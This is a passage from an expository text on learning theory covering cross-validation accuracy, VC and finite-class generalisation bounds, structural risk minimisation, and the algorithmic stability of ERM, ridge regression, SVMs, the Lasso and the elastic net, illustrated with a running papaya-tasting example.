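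The 1997 text also states a theorem that an accurate leave-one-out estimate requires error stability. Nachum and colleagues found a mistake in the proof, which overlooks that increases and decreases in risk can cancel. In their counterexample, the learner returns a predictor whose risk equals the share of positive labels in its training set, but always predicts 0 when it has fewer than n examples. The leave-one-out tests therefore fail exactly on the positive labels, so R_loo equals the risk for every sample. Yet for n = 2, removing one example changes the risk by 1/4 on average. In the abstract of the journal version, Kearns and Ron (1999) claim only that "some form of error stability" is necessary.

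### Setting aside more than one example

In practice, learners often set aside groups of examples. In k-fold cross-validation, the learner divides the data into k equal folds, trains k times, leaving out a different fold each time, and averages the errors on the left-out folds. Leave-one-out is the case k = n. Five and ten folds are common, mostly because they require fewer training runs.

Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2025), in *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error*, split the mean squared error of this estimate into two main parts. The first, squared loss stability, is the mean squared difference between the risk of the predictor trained on all the data and the average risk of the k predictors that are each trained with a different fold left out. The second is the covariance between the errors on different folds. One learner for linear functions in their paper has poor squared loss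 stability, so the estimate is most accurate with as many folds as possible. Fewer folds are better for the majority rule, where the covariance is the larger part.

Their 2026 formulas show how large the effect is for the majority rule with coin-flip labels and n = 1,000:

| Estimate | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Training error | 0.00025 | 0.016 |
| 2 folds | 0.00041 | 0.020 |
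| 10 folds | 0.00060 | 0.024 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.0066 | 0.081 |

Two-fold cross-validation looks good here partly because the rule's risk is 1/2 for any training set, so training on half the data causes no bias. For a learner that still improves quickly with more data, the two-fold error estimate would be biased upward.

Existing stability bounds give the wrong trend here. The actual error shrinks as the number of folds falls, but a bound based on hypothesis stability gets worse, because removing half the data changes the majority much more often than removing one example does. In 2013 Ravi Kumar and colleagues proved a sharper bound using what they called loss stability, which compares losses after removing a single example. Nachum and colleagues show that, for the majority rule with two folds, this bound still exceeds the true mean squared error by a factor of order √n. An earlier theorem,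 published by Kale, Kumar and Vassilvitskii in 2011, has a gap in its proof because it treats the error on a fixed fold as if it were the error on a fresh test point.

The majority rule also shows a limit on how accurate cross-validation can be for any ERM under 0–1 loss whose class contains two predictors that disagree at some input. A distribution can put all its weight on that input and choose between their two labels by a coin flip, and ERM then predicts the majority label, except in ties. The worst-case mean squared error of k-fold cross-validation is therefore at least of order √k/n, which for leave-one-out is 1/√n. A separate validation set of n examples would achieve 1/(4n). The worst case over all learners is larger still. For every k, the 2025 paper constructs a learner for which this error is of order k/n, so averaging over all k folds improves on testing on just one by at most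 a constant factor.

These are worst cases, and stable learners can do much better on a particular distribution. Lei presents central limit theorems showing that the cross-validation estimate is approximately normal if the learner is stable enough. Bayle and colleagues, in 2020, and Austern and Zhou first proved these theorems. Bayle and colleagues also showed how to estimate the variance of the cross-validation estimate consistently, which makes it possible to attach a confidence interval to it.

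Choosing between models is harder than estimating the risk of one. Lei explains that leave-one-out and ordinary k-fold cross-validation can fail to select the right model even in simple linear regression, however large n becomes. The best model and one with a few needless variables both have estimation errors of order 1/√n, and about n test examples are too few to distinguish them reliably. The known remedy is to train on a share of the data that shrinks towards zero as n grows, and test on the rest.

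## Restricting the set of candidate functions

ERM over all functions fails because some function always fits the sample by chance. A learner can guard against this by fixing a smaller hypothesis class before seeing any data. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares the problem to picking an archer for a competition after one trial shot each. A larger group is more likely to include a good archer, but also more likely to include a poor one who hits the bullseye by luck and gets picked.

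### Finite classes

Suppose the class contains N predictors and losses lie between 0 and 1. A bound on the generalisation gap takes three steps:

1. For a single predictor fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality says that training error and risk differ by ε or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2nε²).
2. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. The probability that any of the N predictors has a difference of ε or more is therefore at most 2N·exp(−2nε²).
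3. Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(2N/δ)/(2n))

With probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor in the class then has a training error within ε of its risk, including whichever one ERM picks. For 1,000 predictors, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.023. It would be 0.014 for a single predictor and 0.030 for a million. The excess risk of ERM is at most 2ε, or 0.046 for the 1,000 predictors, because the chosen predictor's training error is at most ε below its risk, and the best predictor's is at most ε above its risk.

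The size of the class, N, matters only through its logarithm, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes to searching the class. If b bits are enough to describe any predictor in the class, then N is at most 2ᵇ and ln N is at most about 0.69b. A rule that has a short description and fits many examples is therefore unlikely to fit them by luck.

The risk bound is tighter for predictors that fit the training data perfectly. A predictor with risk above ε classifies all n training examples correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is below exp(−εn). By a union bound over the N predictors in the class, with probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor with zero training error has risk at most ln(N/δ)/n. In the same setting, this bound is about 0.001.

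The finite-class bound doesn't cover thresholds directly, because there are infinitely many of them. *Understanding Machine Learning* suggests a rough workaround. A computer that stores each threshold in 64 bits can represent at most 2⁶⁴ of them, and the formula gives 0.049 for 10,000 examples. With 32 bits it gives 0.036, although the class is practically the same. The difference arises because the union bound counts the chance of a misleadingly low error separately for each threshold, even though almost equal thresholds have misleadingly low errors on almost the same samples.

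### Counting labellings

Vapnik and Chervonenkis counted the ways a class can label a sample, rather than the predictors in the class. Thresholds can label m distinct points on a line in only m + 1 of the 2ᵐ possible ways. In general, a class of VC dimension d can label m points in at most (em/d)ᵈ ways when m is at least d. For fixed d, this bound grows polynomially in m, while 2ᵐ grows exponentially.

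To use this count, the proof introduces a second, imaginary sample of n examples. If a predictor's training error is far from its risk, its errors on the two samples usually differ too. That difference depends only on how the predictor labels the 2n points, so predictors that label them identically count as one. Once the 2n points are known, the only randomness left is which of them belong to the training set. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies to each labelling, and the union bound extends the result to all of the at most (2en/d)ᵈ labellings.

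*When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) uses the following version. With probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor in the class satisfies

R(f) ≤ R_emp(f) + √((8/n) × [d ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ)])

For thresholds, with d = 1, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the added term is 0.11. This is larger than the 64-bit estimate because the proof loses constant factors, but the result doesn't depend on how a computer stores numbers. Linear classifiers with p inputs have VC dimension p + 1, so with 100 inputs the term rises to 0.72. With only ten papayas, the term is above 2 even for thresholds, so the bound guarantees nothing.

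A finite VC dimension is also necessary if the learner must succeed under every distribution. If the dimension is infinite, the no-free-lunch argument applies to the class at every sample size.

Villa, Rosasco and Poggio (2013), in *On Learnability, Complexity and Stability*, bring these results together in one theorem. For binary classification under 0–1 loss, four statements about a class are equivalent:

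- Some algorithm's risk approaches the lowest in the class at a rate common to all distributions.
- ERM does so.
- Uniform convergence holds at a rate common to all distributions.
- The VC dimension is finite.

A similar theorem holds for regression with bounded labels, under squared or absolute loss. The fat-shattering dimension replaces the VC dimension and must be finite for every positive margin. For a given margin, it is the largest number of inputs at which functions in the class can lie above or below chosen reference values by at least that margin, in every combination. Villa and colleagues describe the extension to other losses as an open question.

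### The sense in which ERM becomes stable

Mukherjee and colleagues looked for a form of stability that would make two seemingly unrelated requirements equivalent for ERM. The first is consistency, meaning that the risk of the returned predictor approaches the lowest in the class. The second is well-posedness, which comes from the study of equations with noisy data and requires that a small change in the data produce a small change in the solution.

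Under their definition, removing one example must rarely change the loss at that example, the risk or the training error by much, and the same rate must hold for every distribution. If an algorithm ignores the order of its examples, these three conditions together make its training error converge to its risk. The explicit bound is weak. If losses are at most 1 and every tolerance and failure probability equals 1/n, the gap exceeds (20/n)^(1/4) with probability at most (20/n)^(1/4), which is 0.067 for a million examples. The converse is false. A rule that ignores its data and answers "tasty" for even n and "not tasty" for odd n has a training error close to its risk, but it violates all three conditions on an island where every papaya is tasty.

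For ERM, the condition on the removed example is enough on its own, and it is also necessary. The reason is that removing an example never lowers ERM's loss on that example. Kearns and Ron used this fact for 0–1 loss, and the same argument works for any loss. The change in loss is therefore never negative, and its average size is the difference between two familiar quantities. With g as the best predictor in the class,

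E|ℓ(f₋ᵢ, zᵢ) − ℓ(f, zᵢ)| = (E[R(f₋ᵢ)] − R(g)) + (R(g) − E[R_emp(f)])

The left-hand side is pointwise hypothesis stability. The first bracket is the expected excess risk of ERM with n − 1 examples, which can't be negative. The second can't be negative either, because f's training error is no higher than g's, and g's expected training error is R(g). The sum goes to zero only if both brackets do. A stable ERM is therefore consistent, and its training error approaches the lowest risk in the class. The memorising rule is unstable on coin-flip labels only because the second bracket equals 1/2.

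Uniform convergence bounds both brackets. Each is at most the expected largest difference between training error and risk over the class, with n − 1 examples for the first bracket and n for the second. For N = 1,000 predictors and n = 10,000 examples, this expected value is at most √(ln(2N)/(2n)), or about 0.0195. Removing an example therefore raises the loss on that example by at most about 0.039 on average, under every distribution.

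Mukherjee and colleagues complete the equivalence using the known result that consistency of ERM under all distributions implies uniform convergence. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that the argument therefore covers only problems where learning requires uniform convergence, such as supervised classification and regression.

The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and for some classes of real-valued functions convergence can be arbitrarily slow. It also covers losses for which no exact minimiser exists, provided the gap between the learner's training error and the infimum over the class shrinks faster than 1/n.

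### Several equally good predictors

Mukherjee and colleagues could not settle whether ERM over such a class also has hypothesis stability, which concerns predictions at fresh points. They knew it does if the class is finite or convex, or if some predictor in it makes no errors. Classes with several distinct lowest-risk predictors are difficult because ERM might keep switching between them.

ERM can be unstable even over a class with only two predictors. Suppose the class contains "always tasty" and "never tasty", and each papaya's label is a fair coin flip. ERM then predicts the majority label in the sample, and its uniform stability under 0–1 loss is 1, the worst possible value. If 51 of 101 papayas are tasty, replacing one tasty papaya with one that isn't reverses every prediction.

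Such a reversal is rare when the replacement is random. It requires the other 100 labels to split evenly, which has probability 0.0796, and the new label to differ from the old one, which has probability 1/2. The chance of a reversal is therefore about 0.04. By the replace-one identity, this is also the expected generalisation gap, because the loss on the new papaya drops from 1 to 0 in every reversal when it enters the training set. The finite-class bound, which does not use stability, puts the gap below 0.15 with probability at least 0.95.

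The chance of a reversal falls much faster if one predictor is better than the other:

| Share of tasty papayas | n = 101 | n = 1,001 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 0.040 | 0.013 |
| 60 per cent | 0.005 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |

Kutin and Niyogi proved the exponential rate for any finite class with a single best predictor, and conjectured that no rate faster than 1/√n is possible when there are several. Rubinstein and Simma (2010), in *On the Stability of Empirical Risk Minimization*, proved the conjecture and showed that ERM achieves this rate. ERM chooses one of the best predictors except with exponentially small probability. Any two of these disagree on some share of inputs, where each is right as often as the other, so comparing their training errors is again like counting fair coin flips. The probability of a near-tie is therefore of order 1/√n. Irrelevant input features can produce several best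 predictors, which Rubinstein and Simma see as a reason to remove such features before training.

Caponnetto and Rakhlin (2006), in *Stability Properties of Empirical Risk Minimization over Donsker Classes*, extended the analysis to infinite classes. They consider all predictors whose training error is within a tolerance ξ of the lowest, and measure the distance between two predictors as the root-mean-square difference between their losses on a fresh example. If the class has finite VC dimension and ξ shrinks faster than 1/√n, the largest distance between any two of these near-minimisers goes to zero in probability. There may be many best predictors that are far apart, but with a large sample the near-minimisers usually all lie in one small region of the class, which varies from sample to sample.

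The two constants show why the tolerance has to shrink that fast. The difference between their training errors has a standard deviation of 1/√n. With ξ = 1/√n, both are near-minimisers in about 68 per cent of samples for all large n. With ξ = 1/n, both are near-minimisers in 16 per cent of samples of 101 papayas, but in only 1.6 per cent of samples of 10,001.

Hypothesis stability follows from this result. After k examples are replaced, the new ERM predictor's error on the old sample is within 2k/n of the minimum, so it is still a near-minimiser if k is small compared with √n. The predictor that ERM chooses from a class of finite VC dimension is therefore unlikely to change much when one example is replaced, or even when the number replaced grows more slowly than √n. For real-valued functions, Caponnetto and Rakhlin assume that the class satisfies a central limit theorem as well as uniform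 convergence, so they left open the case where only uniform convergence holds.

The guaranteed rates are slow. Under further conditions, the distance between near-minimisers shrinks like n^(−γ), with γ less than α/(3(2d + 1)), where d is the VC dimension and α describes how quickly the central limit theorem takes effect. With α = 1/2 and d = 1, γ is below 1/18. The risks of the near-minimisers agree much more closely, with differences that shrink faster than 1/√n, since a jump between two equally good predictors changes the predictions but not the risk.

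Restricting the class does not make ERM uniformly stable, but a strong form of uniform stability does restrict the search. Liu, Lugosi and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic Stability and Hypothesis Complexity*, study linear predictors whose weight vector moves by at most α when one example changes, where α is now a distance. With probability at least 1 − δ, the weights then lie within

α√(2n ln(2/δ))

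of their average over all training sets. If α = 1/n, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this radius is 0.027. In effect the learner searches only a small ball, however large its official class. For bounded inputs and a loss that changes at a limited rate, uniform convergence over the ball gives a bound on the gap with a stability term of order α√log(1/δ). The extra factor of √n in Bousquet and Elisseeff's bound does not appear. The learner can't simply adopt the ball as its hypothesis class, because the centre depends on the unknown distribution.

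### When the class contains no good predictor

A restricted class helps only if it includes a predictor with low risk. *Understanding Machine Learning* divides the risk of ERM into the approximation error, which is the lowest risk in the class, and the estimation error, which is the excess over that minimum. Enlarging the class can lower the approximation error but tends to raise the estimation error. More data reduces only the estimation error.

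Suppose that on another island papayas can be overripe. A fruit is tasty with probability 0.8 if its softness is between 0.3 and 0.7, and with probability 0.2 otherwise. The best threshold is 0.3, which predicts the less likely label for every fruit with softness above 0.7. Its risk is 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.38. The class of intervals, whose rules predict "tasty" only between two cut-off points, contains a rule with risk 0.20. For a large sample, ERM over thresholds has a small gap and a small excess risk, but it errs almost twice as often as the best interval rule.

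The learner usually doesn't know in advance which class is right, so choosing one means relying on some prior knowledge about the problem.

### Structural risk minimisation

Structural risk minimisation lets the data decide among several classes and charges each class for its size. Escande (2023), in *On the Concentration of the Minimizers of Empirical Risks*, traces the theory behind it, like that of ERM, to the work of Vapnik and Chervonenkis in the 1970s. The procedure has three steps:

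1. Before seeing the data, fix a sequence of classes, each containing the one before.
2. Run ERM in every class.
3. For each result, add the VC term for its class to its training error, and return the predictor with the lowest total.

The VC bounds must hold for all classes at once, so each class gets a share of the allowed failure probability. A common choice is δ/(k(k + 1)) for class k, since these shares add up to δ over an infinite sequence of classes. With probability at least 1 − δ, the risk of the returned predictor is then at most the lowest total.

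The table applies this to 10,000 papayas from the second island with δ = 0.05. The larger classes contain rules that predict "tasty" on several separate intervals, and a class that allows up to m intervals has VC dimension 2m. The training errors are approximate typical values.

| Class | VC dimension | Training error | VC term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 1 | 0.380 | 0.113 | 0.493 |
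| One interval | 2 | 0.200 | 0.146 | 0.346 |
| Up to 10 intervals | 20 | 0.196 | 0.363 | 0.559 |
| Up to 100 intervals | 200 | 0.171 | 0.950 | 1.121 |

Plain ERM over the largest class would use the extra intervals to fit runs of atypical fruit, bringing the training error down to 0.171. Structural risk minimisation chooses a single interval, because adding more would reduce the training error by less than it would increase the VC term.

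The guarantee also compares the learner with one given the right class in advance. For every class k, the total is no higher than the training error of the class's lowest-risk predictor plus its VC term. By the law of large numbers, that training error is close to the predictor's risk, so the learner's risk is at most the lowest risk in class k plus the VC term and a small sampling error. This holds for every k, including the class with the best balance between approximation error and size.

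How well the choice works depends on the accuracy of the VC terms. With only 100 papayas and the same training errors, the totals are 1.33 for thresholds and 1.38 for one interval. The procedure would then choose thresholds, whose lowest risk is 0.38, although an interval fits far better. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* calls this kind of bound intentionally conservative in small samples, and that conservatism causes the wrong choice here.

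The sequence can continue without end. Rules with finitely many intervals can label any finite set of distinct points in every possible way, so the combined class has infinite VC dimension. No algorithm can learn this class at a rate that holds for all distributions. Structural risk minimisation still approaches the lowest risk under each distribution, but the number of examples it needs depends on how many intervals a good rule requires, which the learner does not know beforehand.

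## Adding a penalty to the training error

Structural risk minimisation charges a whole class for its size. A penalty charges each predictor separately and leaves the class as large as it was. The usual choice is the squared norm, so the learner minimises

R_emp(f) + λ‖f‖²

where λ > 0 sets the weight of the penalty. For a linear predictor f(x) = w·x, the norm ‖f‖ is the length of the weight vector w.

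The method comes from the Soviet mathematician Andrey Tikhonov, who used it for ill-posed problems, the opposite of well-posed ones. For ERM to be well-posed, stability is not enough: a solution must also exist and be unique, as Poggio, Voinea and Rosasco note in *Online Learning, Stability, and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2011). For linear predictors under squared loss, the penalty settles existence and uniqueness at once. If X is the matrix with one input per row and y is the list of labels, the solution is

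w = (XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀy

Lecture notes from Georgia Tech (2020) derive this formula with λ in place of nλ. Without the penalty, XᵀX may have no inverse, or one that greatly magnifies small errors in y. Adding nλI raises every eigenvalue of XᵀX by nλ, which keeps them all away from zero.

### How one label moves a slope

Suppose the newcomer scores a tasty papaya +1 and any other −1, and predicts the score as wx, where x is now softness minus 0.5. With a single weight, the formula becomes

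w = Σxᵢyᵢ / (Σxᵢ² + nλ)

For the ten papayas, Σxᵢyᵢ is 1.9 and Σxᵢ² is 0.825, so the slope without a penalty is 2.30. If the newcomer mislabels the softest fruit, Σxᵢyᵢ drops by 0.9 and the slope falls to 1.21.

Now suppose ten other fruit come from a single crate and have the same labels, but their softness values lie a hundred times closer to 0.5. The unpenalised slope is then 230, and the same mistake lowers it to 121.

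| λ | Ten spread-out fruit: slope before and after | Ten fruit from one crate: slope before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.30, 1.21 | 230, 121 |
| 0.01 | 2.05, 1.08 | 0.190, 0.100 |
| 0.1 | 1.04, 0.55 | 0.019, 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.18, 0.09 | 0.0019, 0.0010 |

A penalty of λ = 0.01 makes little difference for the spread-out fruit, because Σxᵢ² is already much larger than nλ. For the crate, it cuts the change in slope from 109 to 0.09, so the prediction for a completely mushy papaya, at x = 0.5, moves by 0.045 instead of 55. The penalty has most effect where the data carry little information, as in the crate. However, the penalised slope there is only 0.19, so the learner predicts a score close to zero for every fruit.

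### Why the penalised minimiser is stable

Bousquet and Elisseeff proved that a squared-norm penalty makes ERM uniformly stable whenever the loss is a convex function of the prediction. Their bound uses two constants. The first, σ, limits the steepness of the loss, so that changing a prediction by a changes the loss by at most σ|a|. For the absolute loss, σ is 1.

The second constant, κ, bounds the size of predictions in terms of the norm, with |f(x)| ≤ κ‖f‖ for every input x. For linear predictors, κ is the length of the longest possible input, because |w·x| is at most ‖w‖ × ‖x‖. Kernel methods build predictors from a similarity function k between inputs, and their κ² is the largest value of k(x, x). The Gaussian kernel's similarity falls from 1 towards 0 as two inputs move apart, so its κ is 1, even though its predictors can fit any labels on distinct inputs.

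Let F be the penalised objective on all n examples, and let F₋ᵢ be the same objective without the term ℓ(·, zᵢ)/n. The remaining loss terms keep the factor 1/n, as in the shortcut for ridge regression. The predictor f minimises F, and f₋ᵢ minimises F₋ᵢ. Let Δ = f₋ᵢ − f.

1. Take any predictor g and move a fraction t of the way from f to g. At that point the squared norm equals (1 − t)‖f‖² + t‖g‖² − t(1 − t)‖g − f‖². The average loss is convex, so it is at most (1 − t) times its value at f plus t times its value at g. Hence F is at most (1 − t)F(f) + tF(g) − λt(1 − t)‖g − f‖² there. It is also at least F(f), because f is the minimiser. Combining the two, dividing by t and letting t go to zero gives F(g) ≥ F(f) + λ‖g − f‖². This is strong convexity at work: moving away from the minimiser raises the objective at least quadratically.
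2. Use this inequality once for F, with g = f₋ᵢ, and once for F₋ᵢ, with the roles of the two minimisers exchanged. When we add the results, everything cancels except the loss on the removed example: 2λ‖Δ‖² ≤ [ℓ(f₋ᵢ, zᵢ) − ℓ(f, zᵢ)]/n.
3. The difference in brackets is at most σ|Δ(xᵢ)|, which is at most σκ‖Δ‖. Dividing by 2λ‖Δ‖ leaves ‖Δ‖ ≤ σκ/(2λn).
4. At any example, seen or unseen, the loss therefore changes by at most σκ‖Δ‖, and so

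β ≤ σ²κ²/(2λn)

For a fixed λ, this bound falls in proportion to 1/n, as the 2002 bound on the generalisation gap requires. The replace-one value γ is at most σ²κ²/(λn). Neither bound depends on the number of weights or the VC dimension, so the learner can search a class in which plain ERM would fit any training data.

Step 3 bounds how far the predictor itself moves, which is more than uniform stability requires. Liu and colleagues call this property argument stability. The bound on β can be very loose because the proof does not use any curvature in the losses. For example, the sample mean has β of order 1/n under squared loss with no penalty, but the bound σ²κ²/(2λn) grows without limit as λ goes to zero.

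### Support vector machines and ridge regression

A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier that minimises a penalised hinge loss. For a label y of +1 or −1 and a score g(x), the hinge loss is 1 − y·g(x) if that is positive, and 0 otherwise. The hinge loss has steepness σ = 1, so removing one example changes every score by at most κ²/(2λn). Under the sloped loss with width ρ = 1, the SVM therefore has uniform stability β ≤ κ²/(2λn).

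The table gives values for κ = 1 and 10,000 examples. Its last two columns bound the gap with probability at least 0.95.

| λ | β | Average gap | Bousquet and Elisseeff | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.037 | 0.014 |
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.26 | 0.020 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 2.5 | 0.073 |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 25 | 0.61 |

The 2002 bound becomes useless somewhere between λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01. The bound by Liu and colleagues remains informative there because it uses both how little the weights move and how little the loss changes.

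These figures apply to an SVM without a bias term. In practice, the score usually includes a constant b that isn't penalised, and Bousquet and Elisseeff left open whether their result extends to that case. A small example shows that it does not. If all inputs are identical, the weights stay at zero and b alone determines the score. With 51 tasty papayas out of 101, the hinge loss is lowest at b = 1. If one tasty papaya is replaced with one that isn't tasty, the loss is lowest at b = −1. The SVM simply predicts the majority label, and no value of λ prevents this jump unless the penalty also includes b.

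Ridge regression needs more care, because the squared loss gets steeper as the error grows. For labels between 0 and B, Bousquet and Elisseeff take σ = 2B, which gives

β ≤ 2κ²B²/(λn)

This value of σ is correct only if all predictions also lie between 0 and B. The penalty by itself guarantees less. The zero predictor has an objective of at most B², so the minimiser satisfies λ‖f‖² ≤ B², and its predictions can be as large as κB/√λ in size. Another lemma in the same paper covers this case and leads to σ = 2B(1 + κ/√λ). For B = κ = 1 and 10,000 examples, the two versions are:

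| λ | β if predictions stay between 0 and 1 | β in general |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.0008 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.035 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 2.4 |

For small λ, the general bound grows like 1/(λ²n) instead of 1/(λn).

### How large λ should be

A large λ makes the learner stable but pulls it towards the zero predictor. To find the best compromise, compare the learner's predictor f with any fixed predictor g. Stability and the definition of f give

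E[R(f)] ≤ E[R_emp(f)] + γ ≤ E[R_emp(g) + λ‖g‖²] + γ ≤ R(g) + λ‖g‖² + σ²κ²/(λn)

The second inequality holds because f has the lowest penalised training error, and the third because g does not depend on the sample. The penalty thus adds a bias of order λ, while the remaining instability costs at most order 1/(λn). If ‖g‖ is at most D, the sum of the two terms is smallest at

λ = σκ/(D√n)

where both equal σκD/√n. The average excess risk over g is then at most 2σκD/√n.

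With σ = κ = D = 1 and 10,000 examples, the best λ is 0.01 and the bound is 0.02. A λ ten times larger or smaller raises the bound to 0.101. A learner who doesn't know D can use λ = 1/√n and still get a bound of order 1/√n, with a worse constant. In *Regularization and Stability*, a chapter of their textbook, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) conclude that every problem with a convex loss of limited steepness and a bounded set of weights is learnable.

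In 2002, theory could not quite guarantee a small gap for a single training set with this choice of λ. Bousquet and Elisseeff's bound on the gap is of order 1/(λ√n), which shrinks only if λ is much larger than 1/√n. They suspected that a bound of order 1/√(λn) was possible but left the question open. For bounded losses, Feldman and Vondrak's 2018 result has that form, since it grows like the square root of γ. The 2026 bounds replace this with 1/(λn) + 1/√n, so at λ = 1/√n the gap is of order 1/√n with high probability as well as on average.

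Practitioners usually choose λ by cross-validation. Bousquet and Elisseeff noted that no theory guaranteed a λ chosen this way would shrink slowly enough as n grows.

### Faster rates with high confidence

If the losses themselves are strongly convex, ERM needs no added penalty and its excess risk can fall like 1/n. Suppose each loss changes by at most L per unit of distance in the weights and curves upward at least as fast as (λ/2)‖w‖². (By this convention, the penalty λ‖w‖² has curvature 2λ.) In 2009, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that the average excess risk of ERM is then at most of order L²/(λn). Because excess risk is never negative, Markov's inequality turns this into a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, but the bound is larger by a factor of 1/δ. This argument leaves open whether log(1/δ) could replace 1/δ.

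A short calculation shows why the answer might be yes. Let w* be the best weights and r the excess risk of some other weights w.

1. By strong convexity, r is at least (λ/2)‖w − w*‖².
2. The losses of w and w* on any example differ by at most L‖w − w*‖, so the variance of this difference is at most 2L²r/λ. A bound of this kind, in which variance shrinks along with excess risk, is a Bernstein condition.
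3. The sampling error in comparing w with w* is therefore of order √(L²r·log(1/δ)/(λn)). If r is no larger than this, solving for r gives order L²·log(1/δ)/(λn).

The calculation treats w as fixed in advance, but ERM chooses w from the sample. Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)*, used stability to deal with that dependence. Their bound is

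L² × log n × log(1/δ)/(λn)

up to a constant. The factor log n is the one that also appeared in bounds on the gap at the time. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen removed it in *Algorithmic Stability I*. For a million examples and δ = 10⁻⁶, and leaving out constants, the factor in front of L²/(λn) is a million from Markov's inequality, about 191 in the 2021 bound and about 14 in the new one.

The new proof assumes only that training error rises at least quadratically with the distance to the nearest minimiser, so it also covers problems with several minimisers. It does not require the chosen minimiser to be stable, and it allows for inexact minimisation. If the learner stops with a training error ε above the minimum, the excess risk grows by at most L√(2ε/λ) in the strongly convex case. To keep this below L²/(λn), ε must be at most L²/(2λn²). With L = 1, λ = 0.1 and 1,000 examples, that is 0.000005, far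 smaller than the statistical error of 0.01. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen's bound for a projected subgradient method, a simple step-by-step minimiser, contains a term L²/(λ√T) after T steps, so matching the rate 1/n takes of order n² steps.

When the curvature comes only from an added penalty, these results bound the excess penalised risk. Converting this to a bound on the ordinary excess risk adds up to λ‖g‖², as before. The best λ is again of order 1/√n up to the confidence factor, and the rate returns to 1/√n.

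### Penalties that select features

The Lasso is linear regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, λ(|w₁| + … + |w_d|), instead of the squared norm. It tends to set many weights to exactly zero, so the predictor uses only a few features and is easier to interpret. The penalty is convex but not strongly convex. For example, it is the same for all pairs of positive weights u and v with the same sum, so step 1 of the stability proof fails.

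*Robust Regression and Lasso* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) proves that the Lasso is not uniformly stable. The proof takes a training set, gives every feature an identical copy, and adds one example with label 0 whose inputs are zero on the originals but not on the copies. With that example present, a best solution puts all its weight on the originals and has no loss on the example. Without it, putting all the weight on the copies is equally good, and the loss on the removed example can then be as large as any loss the Lasso produces on an input labelled 0. That loss is a lower bound on β, and it does not shrink as n grows.

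Their argument uses a tie between equally good solutions, which might seem to be a technicality. It isn't, because almost identical features cause the same jump without a tie. Suppose the newcomer measures softness with two gauges, and 999 papayas read 1 on the first gauge and 1.0001 on the second, all with label 1. One odd papaya reads 0 on the first gauge and 1 on the second, with label 0. Under squared loss, removing the odd papaya has the following effect on v, the weight of the second gauge:

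| Penalty | v with the odd papaya | v without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 × (\|u\| + \|v\|) | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 × (u² + v²) | 0.453 | 0.455 |
| Both | 0.408 | 0.409 |

The second gauge gives slightly higher readings, so the Lasso can use a slightly smaller weight on it and therefore selects it. A single contrary example is enough to switch the selection to the first gauge. When the odd papaya is removed from the training set, the loss on it rises from 0.0001 to 0.81. More data would not help, since for any n we can choose two gauges that agree even more closely. The squared penalty divides the weight almost equally between the gauges, and one example barely changes that division.

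*Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2012) extends the result from the Lasso to sparse algorithms in general, showing that an algorithm can't be both sparse and uniformly stable. An algorithm is sparse in this sense if it can drop redundant features, such as one of two identical gauges. The theorem concerns worst-case training sets, and the Lasso can still learn. In their 2008 paper, Xu and colleagues show that the Lasso minimises the worst training error that could arise if each feature's measurements were off by a limited amount. They use this to prove that the Lasso's risk approaches that of the best linear predictor when the penalty shrinks slowly enough.

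The third row of the table is the elastic net, which Hui Zou and Trevor Hastie proposed with gene-expression data in mind. Related genes tend to be active together, and biologists want to find the whole group rather than one arbitrary member. According to *Elastic-Net Regularization in Learning Theory* (2008), the absolute values produce sparsity and the squares share weight among correlated variables. The elastic net can still discard irrelevant features, but it keeps both gauges, so it isn't sparse in the sense of the theorem.

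The stability proof covers the elastic net with almost no change. The sum of absolute weights is convex and appears in both F and F₋ᵢ, so it cancels in step 2 like the losses on the shared examples. The bound σ²κ²/(2λn) still holds, where λ is the coefficient of the squared term alone.

### Other norms and entropy

How much curvature does a penalty need? Wibisono, Rosasco and Poggio (2009), in *Sufficient Conditions for Uniform Stability of Regularization Algorithms*, compare the penalty P at two minimisers f and f′, from training sets that differ in one example, with its value at their midpoint. If

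P(f) + P(f′) − 2P((f + f′)/2) ≥ C‖f − f′‖^ξ

for some C > 0 and ξ > 1, then the stability bound for fixed λ is of order n^(−1/(ξ − 1)). The reason is the same as in step 3: the left-hand side is at most a constant times ‖f − f′‖/(λn), and we can divide by ‖f − f′‖. Strong convexity is the case ξ = 2 and gives 1/n. It includes penalties of the form Σ|wⱼ|^p with p above 1 and up to 2.

The constant C worsens as p approaches 1. If all weights lie between −1 and 1, the curvature of |w|^p is at least p(p − 1), which is 2 for p = 2 but only about 0.01 for p = 1.01. The bound on β is therefore about 200 times larger for p = 1.01, so a penalty that closely imitates the Lasso is stable in theory, but its stability bound is of little use at moderate n.

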